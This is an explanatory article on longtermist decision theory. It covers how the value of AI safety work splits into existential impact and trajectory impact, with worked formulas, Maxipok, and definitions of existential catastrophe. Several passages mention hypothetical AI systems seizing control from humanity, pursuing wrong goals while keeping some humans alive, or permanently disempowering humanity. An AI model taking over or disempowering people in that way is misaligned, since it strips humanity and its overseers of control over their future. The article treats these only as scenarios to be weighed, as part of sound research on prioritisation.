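# Splitting the value of AI safety interventions into existential impact and trajectory impact

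## The idea, its terms and its origin

*Beyond Existential Risk* (MacAskill and Assadi, 2026) named two ways an action can improve the long-run future and gave a formula for them. An action's existential impact is the value it adds by changing the probability of an existential catastrophe. Its trajectory impact is the value it adds by changing how good the future is if no such catastrophe occurs. An existential catastrophe is an event that destroys all or nearly all of the value the long-run future could have had. Human extinction is the clearest example, and a permanent world dictatorship in which almost nothing good ever happens is another. The distinction grew out of longtermism, a group of views in moral philosophy on which what matters most about today's most important decisions is their effect on the far future. It is relevant to AI safety because some projects in the field aim to prevent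 catastrophe and others aim to improve the future if none occurs.

Suppose a funder can support only one of two projects. Project A is research meant to lower the chance that AI systems seize control from humanity. Project B is an attempt to improve the values that developers give to advanced AI systems. *Against Maxipok* is a summary of the 2026 paper from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI and that MacAskill works with. It counts preventing an all-out AI takeover, as Project A aims to do, as traditional existential-risk work. It lists the values of early AI systems, the focus of Project B, among the choices that could shape the future without any catastrophe.

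Suppose the funder scores projects only by how many percentage points of existential risk they remove. If A removes one point and B removes none, B scores zero, even if the values it improves go on to govern civilisation for millions of years. The score is incomplete for A too, because an extra percentage point of survival is worth much more if the surviving futures are very good than if they are mediocre. To compare the projects, the funder also has to know how good the surviving futures are and how much each project changes that.

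### Four terms and a small example

This example uses invented figures. Catastrophe has a value of 0, and the best future humanity could achieve has a value of 100. If the funder does nothing, the chance of avoiding catastrophe is 80%. Half of the futures that avoid catastrophe are worth 80, and half are worth 20.

The average value of the surviving futures is 50. Statisticians call this a conditional expected value, which is the probability-weighted average across only the cases where some condition holds, here that no catastrophe occurs. The plain expected value covers every case. It is the sum of each outcome's value times its probability, or 0.8 × 50 + 0.2 × 0 = 40.

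P is the survival probability, K is the value given survival, and D is the value given catastrophe, which writers often set to zero. A subscript shows which action a number belongs to, and b stands for the baseline, the action against which one compares all the others. MacAskill and Assadi use wasting the time or money under one's control as their baseline. For the funder, that means leaving the grant unspent, so P_b = 0.80, K_b = 50 and D_b = 0.

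If project A raises the survival probability from 0.80 to 0.81 and changes nothing else, expected value rises by 0.5, from 40 to 40.5. If project B instead keeps the survival probability at 0.80 but raises the value given survival from 50 to 51, expected value rises by 0.8, to 40.8. Project B therefore ranks higher by expected value, although project A ranks higher by risk removed because it reduces risk by one percentage point and B doesn't reduce it at all.

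The funder's choice depends on how much B would raise the value of surviving futures. If B raised it only to 50.5, B's gain would be 0.4 and A would be better. The two projects tie when B raises it by 0.625. The risk figure leaves out the size of B's improvement, which is hard to estimate.

### Maxipok and the reply to it

The concept of existential risk is more than two decades older than the split. In *Existential Risks*, Bostrom (2002) sorted dangers by scope (personal, local or global) and intensity (endurable or terminal). He reserved "existential" for dangers that are both global and terminal, which would either annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential".

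Sudden extinction, which Bostrom called a bang, was only one of his four types of existential risk. In a crunch, human life continues but never develops into anything more advanced. In a shriek, an advanced civilisation arises but achieves only an extremely narrow band of what is possible and desirable. In a whimper, such a civilisation gradually and irrevocably loses nearly everything we value. The concept therefore covered some futures in which people or their successors survive from the start. But the loss had to be "drastic", so the definition excluded a lasting loss of a few per cent. It is still an open question where to draw the line, and Greaves (2024) surveys the rival definitions in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*.

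Bostrom made the case for putting such risks first a year later, in *Astronomical Waste*. He observed that every year of delay in settling the reachable universe forfeits a vast number of happy lives, but concluded that utilitarians should still put safety before the speed of technological progress. By safety he meant the probability that colonisation eventually happens at all. Similarly, Maxipok, the rule of thumb in his work from 2002 to 2013, is to maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome without existential catastrophe. Bostrom intended it for people acting out of impersonal concern for humankind. In the notation above, anyone who follows Maxipok ranks actions by P and ignores K, so a funder following it would back project A however much project B improved the surviving futures.

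In his Rutgers University doctoral thesis, *On the Overwhelming Importance of Shaping the Far Future*, Beckstead (2013) accepted that the stakes are enormous but denied that Maxipok follows from this. He described the world's development trajectory as a set of graphs over time, tracking such things as wealth, technology, happiness and culture. Some good deeds have proximate benefits, as when a doctor cures a child's blindness. Some speed up development, moving the world faster along the same graphs. Edison's invention of the light bulb mostly did this, because somebody else would have invented it later. Other good deeds change the graphs themselves, and Beckstead called these trajectory changes. The drafting of the United States Constitution is an example, because the document could easily have been different and is now hard to amend.

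Beckstead roughly estimated that humanity has at least a 1% chance of lasting a billion years and, if it does, at least a 1% chance of lasting 100 trillion. Its expected duration is then at least 10 billion years. Cutting the risk of extinction by one in a million would therefore add 10,000 expected years of civilisation, whereas faster progress could at best put it some decades ahead of where it would otherwise be.

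This supports Bostrom so far, but Beckstead pointed out that an existential risk of x% matters because it takes x% off the expected value of the whole future, and other things can also change that value by some fraction. Teaching the next generation slightly better moral values might do it. A persistent change in social norms could make the future a hundredth, a thousandth or a millionth better without any drastic event. If survival is likely, an improvement of one millionth across all surviving futures is worth about as much as a one-in-a-million cut in risk, since both are fractions of the same enormous total value. Beckstead granted that preventing a catastrophe would be better than making a small trajectory change, but argued that the small change might be much easier to bring about.

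The practical weakness of Beckstead's thesis is that it shows why the value of futures in which humanity survives should be counted, but not how to estimate changes in that value. One can list the largest existential risks and ask what would reduce each. Beckstead doubted that specific guesses about small trajectory changes would be as productive, because their significance is so often impossible to predict, and he fell back on broad measures such as better education and political systems.

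Beckstead's terms also differ from the later ones, which can cause confusion. For him, preventing an existential catastrophe is itself an extreme trajectory change, whereas trajectory impact in the 2026 sense excludes it. He came closer to the later idea the following year in *A relatively atheoretical perspective on astronomical waste* (Beckstead, 2014), where he wrote that it is important to ensure that humanity's trajectory is as good as possible if humanity survives into the distant future. K includes the same condition of survival. Beckstead also applied the idea to AI, recommending in a talk that it be classed under long-term path dependence and lock-in rather than with global catastrophic risks. Lock-in here means entering a state that civilisation is extremely unlikely ever to leave.

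In 2013, Bostrom replied to Beckstead that many trajectory changes already count as existential catastrophes, because the term includes getting permanently stuck in a radically suboptimal state. In a passage that MacAskill and Assadi quote, he wrote that the concept of existential catastrophe is most useful when likely scenarios "fall relatively sharply into two distinct categories", very good and very bad. If plausible futures instead spread continuously between these extremes, the concept is less useful and a more complicated calculation is needed. Bostrom leaned towards the view that futures do divide sharply, because extinction is close to all-or-nothing and many sufficiently good civilisations might approach the best possible track over time.

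This position is more modest than the rule of thumb suggests when people repeat it on its own. It makes Maxipok depend on a claim about how futures cluster, which could be false. MacAskill and Assadi later used the name Dichotomy for a strict version of this claim, in which possible futures cluster near either zero value or one high value, whatever we do.

### Average value times duration

*Shaping Humanity's Longterm Trajectory*, an essay the philosopher Toby Ord posted in July 2023, models the value of humanity's future as its average value over time multiplied by its duration. The Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site where much of this debate took place, lists the essay under *trajectory change*. In his book *What We Owe the Future*, MacAskill had called an increase in the average "effecting a positive trajectory change" and an increase in duration "ensuring civilisational survival".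 In *Existential risk, and an alternative framework*, a comment on Ord's essay, he complained that the term "existential risk" blurs the two together.

MacAskill objected that Ord had confused existential risk with extinction risk by treating a 20% near-term existential risk as an 80% chance of survival. He pointed out that humanity can suffer an existential catastrophe and go on living.

MacAskill wanted to separate average value from duration because some moral and empirical views make one far more important than the other. Average value matters more if the future is likely to be worthless or bad, since prolonging it then gains nothing. It also matters more if a civilisation of non-human origin would take over our resources and use them about as well as we would. Duration matters more if value has a low ceiling that almost any surviving civilisation would reach, or if survivors would very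 probably converge on the right morality.

MacAskill suggested that duration is close to binary: either we die out within the next thousand years or we last for billions of years. Average value, by contrast, could lie anywhere between the best and worst possible. Considering only drastic changes therefore makes sense for duration but very little sense for average value.

In a reply to another reader under the same essay, Ord said he preferred to draw a full trajectory for each option and compare them directly, instead of assuming a default trajectory as the baseline and subtracting it from every alternative. Both methods lead to the same choice between two actions, because subtracting the same number from both leaves their order unchanged. But the baseline used affects how much of an action's value is attributed to survival and how much to improvement.

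### The SF model and the named split

In August 2025, MacAskill's essay series *Better Futures* presented another version, the SF model, which he developed with the economist Philip Trammell. It approximates the expected value of the future as Surviving times Flourishing. Surviving is a probability and replaces Ord's duration, while Flourishing is the value of the future if we survive and replaces his average over time. These correspond roughly to P and K, with catastrophe worth nothing, so the product in the funder's example is 0.8 × 50 = 40. The model estimates the future's value under one course of action. To credit a particular project, we need to calculate the product with and without it, then use a rule to decide how much of the difference to attribute to each factor.

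MacAskill and Assadi supplied that rule in January 2026, in a paper that had lain dormant for years until discussions with Trammell brought them back to it. In words, an action's gain over the baseline is the change in survival probability times the value that surviving futures would have had under the baseline, plus the change in the value of surviving futures times the survival probability under the action. In symbols, for an action x:

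ΔEV_x = (P_x − P_b)K_b + P_x(K_x − K_b)

The existential impact is (P_x − P_b)K_b, and the trajectory impact is P_x(K_x − K_b). The formula measures value relative to catastrophe, which amounts to setting D to zero.

The boundary between the parts follows the definition of catastrophe, and so it does not match the boundary between duration and average value in the 2023 exchange. A permanent tyranny shows the difference:

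| What an action prevents | Existential catastrophe (Bostrom's sense) | Trajectory change (Beckstead's sense) | Factor in the 2023 exchange | Part of the 2026 split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early extinction of civilisation | Yes | Yes | Duration | Existential impact |
| A permanent tyranny of almost no value | Yes | Yes | Average value | Existential impact |
| A lasting loss of 5% of the future's value | No | Yes | Average value | Trajectory impact |

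The third row comes from a case that MacAskill and Assadi call Strong World Government. In it, advanced bioweapons have given small terrorist groups the power to kill everyone on Earth. If the world's governments unite, the risk of extinction from bioterrorism this century falls from 1% to 0%. The union also locks in more authoritarian control and less cultural and moral diversity, which lowers the value of civilisation by 5% at all future times. If extinction counts as 0 and the undiminished future as 100, the union lowers expected value from 99 to 95, but a follower of Maxipok would still have to support it.

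Defining the two parts also let MacAskill and Assadi restate Maxipok as a claim that is either true or false. Their version is that, in the decisions with the highest stakes for the long-term future, any action that is near-best on overall impact is also close to near-best on existential impact. They illustrate "near-best" with 90% of the maximum possible and "close to near-best" with 88%. This is stricter than anything Bostrom committed himself to, since he proposed Maxipok only as a rule of thumb.

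## Calculating the two parts

The formula in *Beyond Existential Risk* follows from ordinary expected value in a few lines. With catastrophe worth zero, the expected value of the future under an action x is P_xK_x, the chance of survival times the average value of the futures that survive. Under the baseline it is P_bK_b. The action's overall impact is the difference:

ΔEV_x = P_xK_x − P_bK_b

Both factors may have changed, so the difference doesn't yet show how much each contributed. The trick is to imagine a halfway point, where survival has already moved to P_x but the surviving futures are only as good as they were under the baseline. Its expected value is P_xK_b. Subtracting that amount and adding it back leaves the total as it was:

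ΔEV_x = P_xK_x − P_xK_b + P_xK_b − P_bK_b

The first two terms have P_x in common and the last two have K_b in common, so:

ΔEV_x = P_x(K_x − K_b) + (P_x − P_b)K_b

The part that begins with P_x is the trajectory impact, and the part that ends with K_b is the existential impact. The formula is exact, so it holds for large and small changes, and for harmful and good actions.

MacAskill and Assadi illustrate the split with a graph in which area represents expected value. The original rectangle is P_b wide and K_b high. An action that raises both factors makes it wider and taller, and the gain is the L-shaped region added. Existential impact is the strip down the side, which is P_x − P_b wide but only K_b high. Trajectory impact is the strip along the top, which is K_x − K_b high and runs the full new width, P_x. The top strip therefore includes the corner of the L, whose area, (P_x − P_b)(K_x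 − K_b), is the interaction term. This term would be zero if the action had changed only one of the factors.

### Strong World Government in numbers

In Strong World Government, the two parts have opposite signs. Uniting the world's governments raises P from 0.99 to 1 and lowers K from 1 to 0.95, where 1 is the value of the undiminished future. The existential impact is 0.01 × 1 = +0.01, and the trajectory impact is 1 × (−0.05) = −0.05. The overall impact is −0.04, which matches the fall in P × K from 0.99 to 0.95.

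Whether the union is worth having depends on the sizes chosen for the two effects. A union that removed a 1% risk would break even if it made the future 1% worse. If the risk of extinction from bioterrorism had been 10%, with everything else the same, the existential impact would have been +0.10 and the overall impact +0.05, so the union would have been worth having. In general, an action that raises the chance of survival and lowers the quality of the future breaks even when K_x/K_b equals P_b/P_x.

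### Other ways to divide the same total

The halfway point in the derivation could just as well have been P_bK_x, where the surviving futures have already improved and the chance of survival hasn't yet moved. The same algebra then gives:

ΔEV_x = (P_x − P_b)K_x + P_b(K_x − K_b)

The total is the same, but the corner of the L now counts as existential impact. A third option is to report the corner separately, which gives three parts: (P_x − P_b)K_b for survival, P_b(K_x − K_b) for quality, and the interaction term. A fourth is to divide the corner equally between existential and trajectory impact. This is equivalent to multiplying the change in P by the average of K_b and K_x, and the change in K by the average of P_b and P_x.

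Suppose an action raises P from 0.2 to 0.4 and K from 0.1 to 0.3. These figures are invented, and the changes are deliberately large. Expected value rises from 0.02 to 0.12, a gain of 0.10, which the four methods divide as follows:

| Method | Existential impact | Trajectory impact | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published order | 0.02 | 0.08 | Included in trajectory |
| Reverse order | 0.06 | 0.04 | Included in existential |
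| Three parts | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| Midpoint | 0.04 | 0.06 | Half in each |

The trajectory impact is four times the existential impact in the published order, but smaller than the existential impact in the reverse order. Whether this is mainly an existential-risk intervention therefore depends on the method chosen.

The published order suits a discussion of Maxipok because it multiplies the change in P by K_b, which is the same for every action under comparison. As long as K_b is positive, ranking actions by existential impact gives the same result as ranking them by P, as Maxipok recommends. The reverse order can give a different ranking. Suppose two more invented actions start from the same baseline. One raises P to 0.4 and leaves K unchanged, while the other raises P only to 0.3 but also raises K to 0.3. Their existential impacts are 0.02 and 0.01 in the published order, but 0.02 and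 0.03 in the reverse order, which ranks the action that does less for survival first.

In the published order, trajectory impact includes the whole interaction term. When an action improves both factors by a lot, this makes the case for working on trajectories look stronger than it is, so anyone quoting the ratio of the two parts should also give the three-part version.

The choice of order usually makes little difference. Switching from the published order to the reverse multiplies existential impact by K_x/K_b and divides trajectory impact by P_x/P_b. If an action changes both P and K by less than 1% of their starting values, neither part moves by much more than 1%. In Strong World Government, the reverse order changes the parts only slightly, from +0.01 and −0.05 to +0.0095 and −0.0495. Most single grants change P and K by far less than that, though a treaty between the major powers might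 not.

The changes have to be small relative to the starting values, though, not just in percentage points. Forethought's *The Basic Case for Better Futures* (2025) uses the illustrative figures of an 80% chance of survival and surviving futures worth 10% of the best feasible one. If an action adds one percentage point to each, its existential impact is 0.0010 in the published order and 0.0011 in the reverse. These differ by 10% because one percentage point is a tenth of the starting 10% value. The trajectory impact barely changes, from 0.0081 to 0.0080.

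The order can also change the sign of the existential impact. Suppose surviving futures are bad on average under the baseline, with K_b = −0.1, and an action makes them good on average, with K_x = 0.1, while raising P from 0.5 to 0.6. In the published order, the action's existential impact is −0.01, because it makes a bad future more likely. In the reverse order it is +0.01, because the change from K_b to K_x is counted first and the future made more likely is a good one. The overall impact is +0.11 in both orders.

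### The same problem in demography and economics

Demographers face the same problem when they compare populations. A town's overall death rate depends on its mix of ages and on the death rate at each age, so a gap between two towns can come from either or both. In 1955 the sociologist and demographer Evelyn Kitagawa published a method for explaining differences in death rates, or any other rate, between two populations. According to *Oaxaca-Blinder Meets Kitagawa* (Oaxaca and Sierminska, 2023), her two-part method multiplies the difference in each age group's share of the population by the average of the two towns' death rates for that group, and the difference in death rates by the average of the two shares. This applies the midpoint method to each age group and adds up the results. Kitagawa also gave a three-part version that reports the interaction separately.

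In an invented example, 40% of people in town A are old, and 50 in every 1,000 old people there die each year. In town B, 20% are old, and 40 in every 1,000 of them die. Among the young, 5 in every 1,000 die in both towns. The overall rates are 23 and 12 per 1,000, so the gap is 11. With Kitagawa's averages, age mix accounts for 8 of the 11 and death rates for 3. Age mix accounts for 7 if town B's death rates are the standard, and 9 if town A's are.

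Economists have the same difficulty with wage gaps. In 1973 Ronald Oaxaca and Alan Blinder separately published a method that uses linear regression to split the average gap between two groups into a part due to their characteristics, such as schooling, and a part due to the coefficients, which measure how much each group is paid for those characteristics. Oaxaca interpreted the second part as an estimate of discrimination. Suppose, again with invented figures, that pay depends only on schooling, that men average 12 years of it and earn 2 an hour for each year, and that women average 10 years and earn 1.5 for each. The gap is 24 − 15 = 9. With men's pay per year as the reference, schooling explains 4 and the remaining 5 looks like discrimination. With women's as the reference, schooling explains 3 and the remainder is 6, so the same data give an estimate of discrimination that is a fifth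 higher.

Oaxaca and Sierminska show that Kitagawa's method is a special case of the Oaxaca-Blinder method. The two coincide when the outcome is yes or no, the explanatory variables are categories, and the researcher fits an ordinary linear regression to the probability of a yes. Both must also use the same reference, such as the simple average. The split of P and K is closer to Kitagawa's method, since it needs no regression and works directly on a product.

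A more principled argument for the midpoint comes from game theory. In 1953, Lloyd Shapley proposed giving each member of a team the average amount they add to its winnings on joining, taken over every order in which the members could join. Economists use the same rule to split differences between factors. With only P and K there are two orders, and averaging them gives the midpoint figures of 0.04 and 0.06. With three factors there are six orders. Unlike the published order, the Shapley rule treats the factors alike, but it makes existential impact depend on K_x, so existential impact no longer matches Maxipok. The midpoint seems fairer for a general report on what an action did, but the published order is better for testing whether someone can safely rank actions by survival alone.

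All these methods explain a difference between two situations, which is not the same as measuring how important a factor is. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Standardization and Decomposition of Rates*, a manual that covers rates formed by multiplying several factors, uses poverty as an example. Race may strongly predict whether a given person is poor, but if a population's racial composition has hardly changed between two years, it explains little of the change in the poverty rate. Similarly, an action can have zero existential impact even if survival matters enormously, because zero only means that the action didn't change the chance of survival.

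### Baselines and combined actions

Every figure so far is relative to a baseline. In Strong World Government, the baseline was leaving the world's governments separate. If the union already exists and the question is whether to dissolve it, P falls from 1 to 0.99 and K rises from 0.95 to 1. The overall impact changes from −0.04 to +0.04, but the parts change from +0.01 and −0.05 to −0.0095 and +0.0495, so they differ slightly in size as well as in sign. Swapping the action and the baseline has the same effect as using the reverse order and flipping the signs. Only a method that treats the action and the baseline alike, such as the midpoint, gives parts that change only in sign when the two are swapped.

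This matters when someone compares two options with each other instead of with wasting the money. If both options are scored against the common baseline, subtracting one existential impact from the other gives the difference in survival probability, valued at K_b. Using one option as the baseline for the other gives the same difference, valued at the baseline option's own K. Both methods are legitimate, but a table that mixes their figures is meaningless.

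The parts also fail to add up when actions are combined. In the earlier example, suppose one project raises P from 0.2 to 0.4 and another raises K from 0.1 to 0.3. Alone, the survival project has an existential impact of 0.02 and the quality project has a trajectory impact of 0.04. Doing both gains 0.10, because improving the future is worth more when survival is more likely, and vice versa. If each funder assumed that the other project was going ahead anyway, the first would claim 0.06 and the second 0.08, for a total of 0.14 when the joint gain is only 0.10.

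Adding the separate scores of two projects that both work on survival can overstate their combined value. If the risk is 20% and each project would halve it, each alone removes ten percentage points, but together they remove fifteen. A foundation can add up the scores of small, unrelated grants without much error. For a portfolio large enough to change P or K substantially, it has to estimate both for the whole portfolio and apply the formula once.

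### Assumptions behind the numbers

The formula sets the value of catastrophe at zero. If catastrophe would leave some fixed value, K must be the surplus over that value, and if actions change that value, the formula needs another term. K is also an average over all surviving worlds, so K_x can differ from K_b because different worlds survive, even if no future has improved.

Expected value is also neutral about risk, so a certain future worth 50 counts the same as equal chances of 80 and 20. The funder's example assumed those equal chances, with project A raising survival from 0.80 to 0.81 and project B raising the average, K, from 50 to 51. Someone averse to risk might score each outcome by the square root of its value, so that gains at the top count for less. Project A then adds 0.067 to the expected score. Project B adds 0.087 if it raises the poor futures from 20 to 22, but only 0.044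 if it raises the good ones from 80 to 82. B therefore beats A in the first case but not the second, although K rises to 51 in both. The algebra also works with these scores, provided catastrophe still scores zero, but it then splits the expected score instead of the expected value.

Risk neutrality has consequences that few people accept. MacAskill and Assadi describe a utopia of a hundred billion happy, free people, without war or unnecessary suffering. They find it intuitive that no future could be good enough to justify giving up this guaranteed utopia for a 0.1% chance of that better future and a 99.9% chance of painless extinction. Yet the formula favors the gamble whenever the better future is worth more than a thousand times the utopia. One can avoid this result by being averse to risk or by holding that value has an upper limit, but either choice changes K.

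*Beyond Existential Risk* defines P_x as the probability of no catastrophe conditional on x. This can be read evidentially, as how likely survival is once one learns that x has happened, or causally, as how likely x would make survival. Suppose a safety law has no effect, and competent and incompetent governments are equally common. Competent governments pass the law 80% of the time and incompetent ones 20% of the time, and the chance of survival is 90% under competent governments and 70% under incompetent ones. Survival is then 86% likely given the law and 74% likely without it, so the law raises P by 12 percentage points on the evidential reading and by zero on the causal one. Decision theorists disagree about which reading should guide choices, but most people have the causal one in mind when they score a policy's effects. Data comparing places with and without a policy don't measure that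 causal effect directly.

### Whether the expected value exists

The most radical objection is that K may not be a number. In *The Unexpected Value of the Future* (2026), the philosopher Hayden Wilkinson starts from three claims that many longtermists accept: a life counts equally whenever it occurs, an outcome's value is the sum of the value in individual lives, and the best option is the one with the highest expected value. He argues that, given what we know about the distant future, these claims together may imply that none of our options is better than any other.

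The problem arises with gambles that have no expected value even though every possible payoff is finite. In the Pasadena game, a standard example from decision theory, someone tosses a coin until it first lands heads, and the payoffs alternate between gains and losses that grow as the run gets longer. Multiplying each payoff by its probability gives the series 1 − 1/2 + 1/3 − 1/4 + .... The terms converge to a finite total in that order, but rearranging them can give any total, and nothing about the game favours one order.

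One might reply that nobody will ever play the Pasadena game, and Wilkinson concedes that its bare possibility isn't a convincing reason for worry. The main argument uses a model of life in space. Life spreads in clusters far enough apart that a disaster in one can't reach the others. Each cluster may die out or found a new one, and founding is at least as likely as dying. Total value is proportional to the number of years that all clusters exist, and it may be positive or negative, since the future might be one of misery. The resulting distribution resembles what Wilkinson calls the Aquila game, in which the probability density of a total value v is

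p(v) = a / (b + |v|√|v|)

for some positive constants a and b. Enormous values are very unlikely here, but their probability falls too slowly as they grow. The positive half of the calculation comes to plus infinity and the negative half to minus infinity, so there is no sum. Mixing the game with any better-behaved forecast, at any probability above zero, leaves the mixture without an expected value too.

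The obvious objections don't solve this problem. Perpetual growth may be physically impossible, but Wilkinson replies that we don't know that it is. We also can't be sure that a disaster could strike every cluster at once, and the problem remains in the scenarios where it couldn't. Even if good futures are likelier than bad ones, a lopsided version of the game still has no expected value.

This would mean that P is still a well-defined probability but K_b and K_x don't exist. Wilkinson tests repairs on cases that closely match the split: raising the chance of survival, making surviving futures more likely to be good, and doing both at once. One repair, Relative Expectation Theory, lines up the two options' outcomes from worst to best and averages the differences between them. It correctly favours making surviving futures better, but it gives no answer when the chance of survival changes.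 An evaluator who relied on it could compare trajectory changes but not changes in existential risk.

Another repair, Invariant Value Theory, cuts off equal slices of probability at the best and worst ends, calculates the expected value of what is left, and takes the limit as the slices shrink to zero. In the symmetric Aquila game the two ends cancel to give zero, so a better chance of survival is worth nothing. If good futures are more likely than bad ones, an extended version of the theory that compares options in pairs ranks a better chance of survival above a worse one and better futures above worse ones. But it follows from the definition that the limit for the lopsided game on its own is then infinite, so there's still no finite K to put into the formula. The theory also implies that even the slightest improvement in the odds of a good long-run future outweighs any finite benefit to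 people alive today. And it violates Independence, the principle that mixing two options with the same third option shouldn't change the preference between them.

The other solution is risk aversion, because the expected score is finite if the scoring rule compresses extreme values enough. Wilkinson thinks risk aversion is unnecessary if the simple model is roughly right, but concedes that more complicated models of the future might restore the argument for it.

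MacAskill and Assadi give a reason to doubt the premise. Current physics seems to imply that matter and energy in the accessible universe can take only finitely many arrangements. If so, total value has a limit and K exists. The dispute is then about whether it is reasonable to give a probability of exactly zero to a future without such a limit. But they also describe how expected value could grow without limit even in a finite universe. Suppose one isn't sure whether the best use of resources is ten, a thousand or a hundred thousand times as good as ordinary uses, and so on. If each hypothesis is at least a hundred times as extreme as the one before, and always more than a hundredth as likely, each adds more to the average than the last, and the average has no finite value. They take this as a reason to distrust the methods of comparing moral theories that produce it.

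In practice, anyone who puts numbers into the formula sets some limit on the value of the future, and should state that limit. Forethought's scale has an explicit limit, with the best feasible future worth 1.

### Deriving the SF model

The SF model estimates the value of the future as Surviving times Flourishing. It resembles the product PK but depends on several further assumptions, which Forethought sets out in its derivation.

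The value of a future here means how much better or worse the universe is for having contained intelligent life that began on Earth. An action's expected value has two parts, one from now until 2100 and one from everything after. Longtermists hold that the later part determines which actions are best, so the model drops the earlier one. Failing to survive this century is defined as being locked into a future of zero value, so the later part equals the probability that we survive times the expected value of the future if we do.

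Getting through this century isn't enough, however. Let S be the probability of doing so, Q the probability of then surviving the much longer period that follows (say a billion years), and F the expected value of the future if both happen. Then:

EV(future) = S × Q × F + S × (1 − Q) × (value of surviving this century but not the later ones)

If nearly all the value lies in the very distant future, the second term is close to zero, which leaves S × Q × F. If we also assume that no action under comparison changes Q, we can divide every option's value by Q, a positive number, without changing the ranking. This leaves S × F.

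A future run by misaligned AI would probably not be worth exactly zero, so under a strict definition of survival we would count as having survived an AI takeover, and most current work on existential risk would fall under Flourishing. Forethought therefore counts a future as a failure to survive if its value is within 0.1 percentage points of zero, on a scale where 100% is the value of a future at the 99.99th percentile of one's expectations. The model also assumes that F is positive.

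The product PK needs none of the following:

| Additional assumption in the SF model | Consequence if it is false |
|---|---|
| Effects before 2100 are too small to matter | The model undervalues actions that mainly help people alive now |
| Surviving this century and failing later is worth almost nothing | It undervalues a civilisation that flourishes for some centuries and then ends |
| No action changes the chance of surviving later centuries | It misses part of an action's effect on survival |
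| Futures within 0.1 percentage points of zero can count as zero | It ignores differences among very bad outcomes |
| Surviving futures are good on average | Raising S does harm |

The third assumption is easy to check with invented numbers. If S is 0.8, Q is 0.5 and F is 0.1, the future is worth 0.04 and S × F is 0.08. A project that raises F to 0.12 increases both by a fifth. A project that raises Q to 0.6 also increases the future's value by a fifth, but S × F doesn't change, so the project has no value in the model.

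When P covers catastrophes at any date, it equals S × Q, and K is the same as F. The product SF then splits the same way as PK, into an existential impact of (S_x − S_b)F_b and a trajectory impact of S_x(F_x − F_b). If Q is the same for every action, leaving it out enlarges both parts by the same factor, so their ratio doesn't change.

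## Deciding what counts as a catastrophe and what counts as zero value

Before putting numbers into either formula, an evaluator has to sort possible futures into catastrophes and survivals. Where the evaluator draws the line doesn't change an action's total value, but it can make the same action look like pure trajectory work or like existential-risk work that barely affects the trajectory.

### Extinction and lost potential

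The narrowest definition of catastrophe counts only human extinction. Greaves points out that humanity will die out eventually, if only because the universe won't support life forever, so only premature extinction should count. She also argues that something need not have gone wrong if Homo sapiens evolved into another species or gave way to successors just as intelligent and sentient. She therefore amends the definition to the premature extinction of Earth-originating, intelligent, sentient life.

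Even this leaves out some outcomes that seem about as bad. After an all-out nuclear war, the survivors might live at subsistence level and never rebuild. A totalitarian regime might use advanced technology to rule the world forever. In *Beyond Existential Risk*, MacAskill and Assadi add the case of a superintelligent AI with the wrong goals that creates a nearly worthless future but keeps some humans alive, as people preserve giant pandas.

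Some writers would rather keep such cases under a different heading. *Longtermist (especially x-risk) terminology has biasing assumptions* objects that an "existential catastrophe" could then be a civilisation that lasts until the end of the universe but with much less welfare than we had imagined. The word "existential" is awkward there. An extinction-only definition is also easier to apply, because it needs no judgement about how good a future is. Under that definition, however, K averages over both permanent tyrannies and near-utopias, and preventing a tyranny counts as trajectory impact.

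Bostrom and Ord define existential catastrophe in terms of lost potential, so their definitions include tyrannies. Ord's 2020 book *The Precipice* defines it as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. This definition doesn't mention extinction separately because extinction destroys that potential too.

Greaves concludes that the most sensible reading of lost "potential" is lost expected value. Potential could instead mean the value of the best future that is still possible, but she points out that almost nothing ever becomes strictly impossible. She imagines a global dictatorship that will very probably last until humanity dies out, with about a 1% chance that someone overthrows it. The best possible future is as good as before, so on this reading nothing terrible has happened. To count the dictatorship as a catastrophe, we have to consider how unlikely the good futures have become.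 Ord also discusses a reading on which potential is the value we should expect if humanity follows the best possible course. Greaves rejects this too, because in many of the scenarios people fear, humanity would not follow that course.

The worst outcomes can also be defined without mentioning value. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, distinguish between extinction, irreversible collapse and permanent disempowerment, in which humanity loses all meaningful influence over the course of civilisation and any realistic way of regaining it. Under permanent disempowerment, people might still be alive and prosperous. If the AI systems in charge ran an excellent future, a definition based on value wouldn't class this as a catastrophe, so an evaluator using such a definition needs a view on what the AI systems would do next before deciding whether a case of disempowerment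 counts as one.

### Judging by results or by prospects

If we define an existential catastrophe by the value lost, we can measure the loss after the fact (*ex post*) or by what anyone could have expected at the time (*ex ante*). On Greaves's *ex post* definition, an existential catastrophe is an event that causes the loss of a large fraction of the value of humanity's future. She measures that value as the amount that would be lost if humanity went extinct immediately and painlessly.

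This makes the label hard to apply in advance, because a dictatorship that looks permanent may fall after ten years. Even helping somebody across the road slightly changes who is born later, and it would count as an existential catastrophe if that change led to a permanent tyranny a century from now. Greaves thinks this is a little strange but not obviously a problem, since nobody could have foreseen the result.

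The *ex ante* version replaces value with expected value. If E is the expected value of the future as things stand, E_C its expected value given the event, and E_X its expected value given immediate painless extinction, the event is an existential catastrophe when

E − E_C > α(E − E_X)

where α is some large fraction. Greaves suggests 90% but thinks 50% would also be reasonable.

The phrase "given the event" can be read evidentially or causally, as can P_x, the probability of survival given an action. Suppose a dictatorship takes power and people hope to overthrow it, but the regime has secretly used AI to make itself permanent. Discovering this would be terrible news, so on the evidential reading the discovery itself counts as an existential catastrophe. Greaves prefers the causal reading, on which the catastrophe happened when the regime took over and the discovery only revealed it.

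A definition of catastrophe might also require that the loss be permanent. Greaves describes a sadist who creates more tortured people this century than would ever live after 2200, but history then continues as before. The loss of expected value could be as large as in extinction, even though civilisation recovers.

These definitions classify events, but to use P, K and D we have to classify whole futures. Suppose the dictatorship with a 1% chance of escape does fall, and a good future follows. That future counts as survival if we classify by results, but if we classify by prospects, the takeover was already a catastrophe, so the good future counts among the catastrophes and makes D greater than zero.

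The SF model's threshold is instead within 0.1 percentage points of zero. Greaves compares a catastrophe with the future we should expect, while Forethought compares it with a future at the 99.99th percentile, nearly the best we could hope for. These two futures can differ greatly in value. If the expected future is worth 10% of the best feasible one and extinction is worth zero, Greaves's threshold is 1% with α at 90% and 5% with α at 50%, which is ten and fifty times Forethought's 0.1%.

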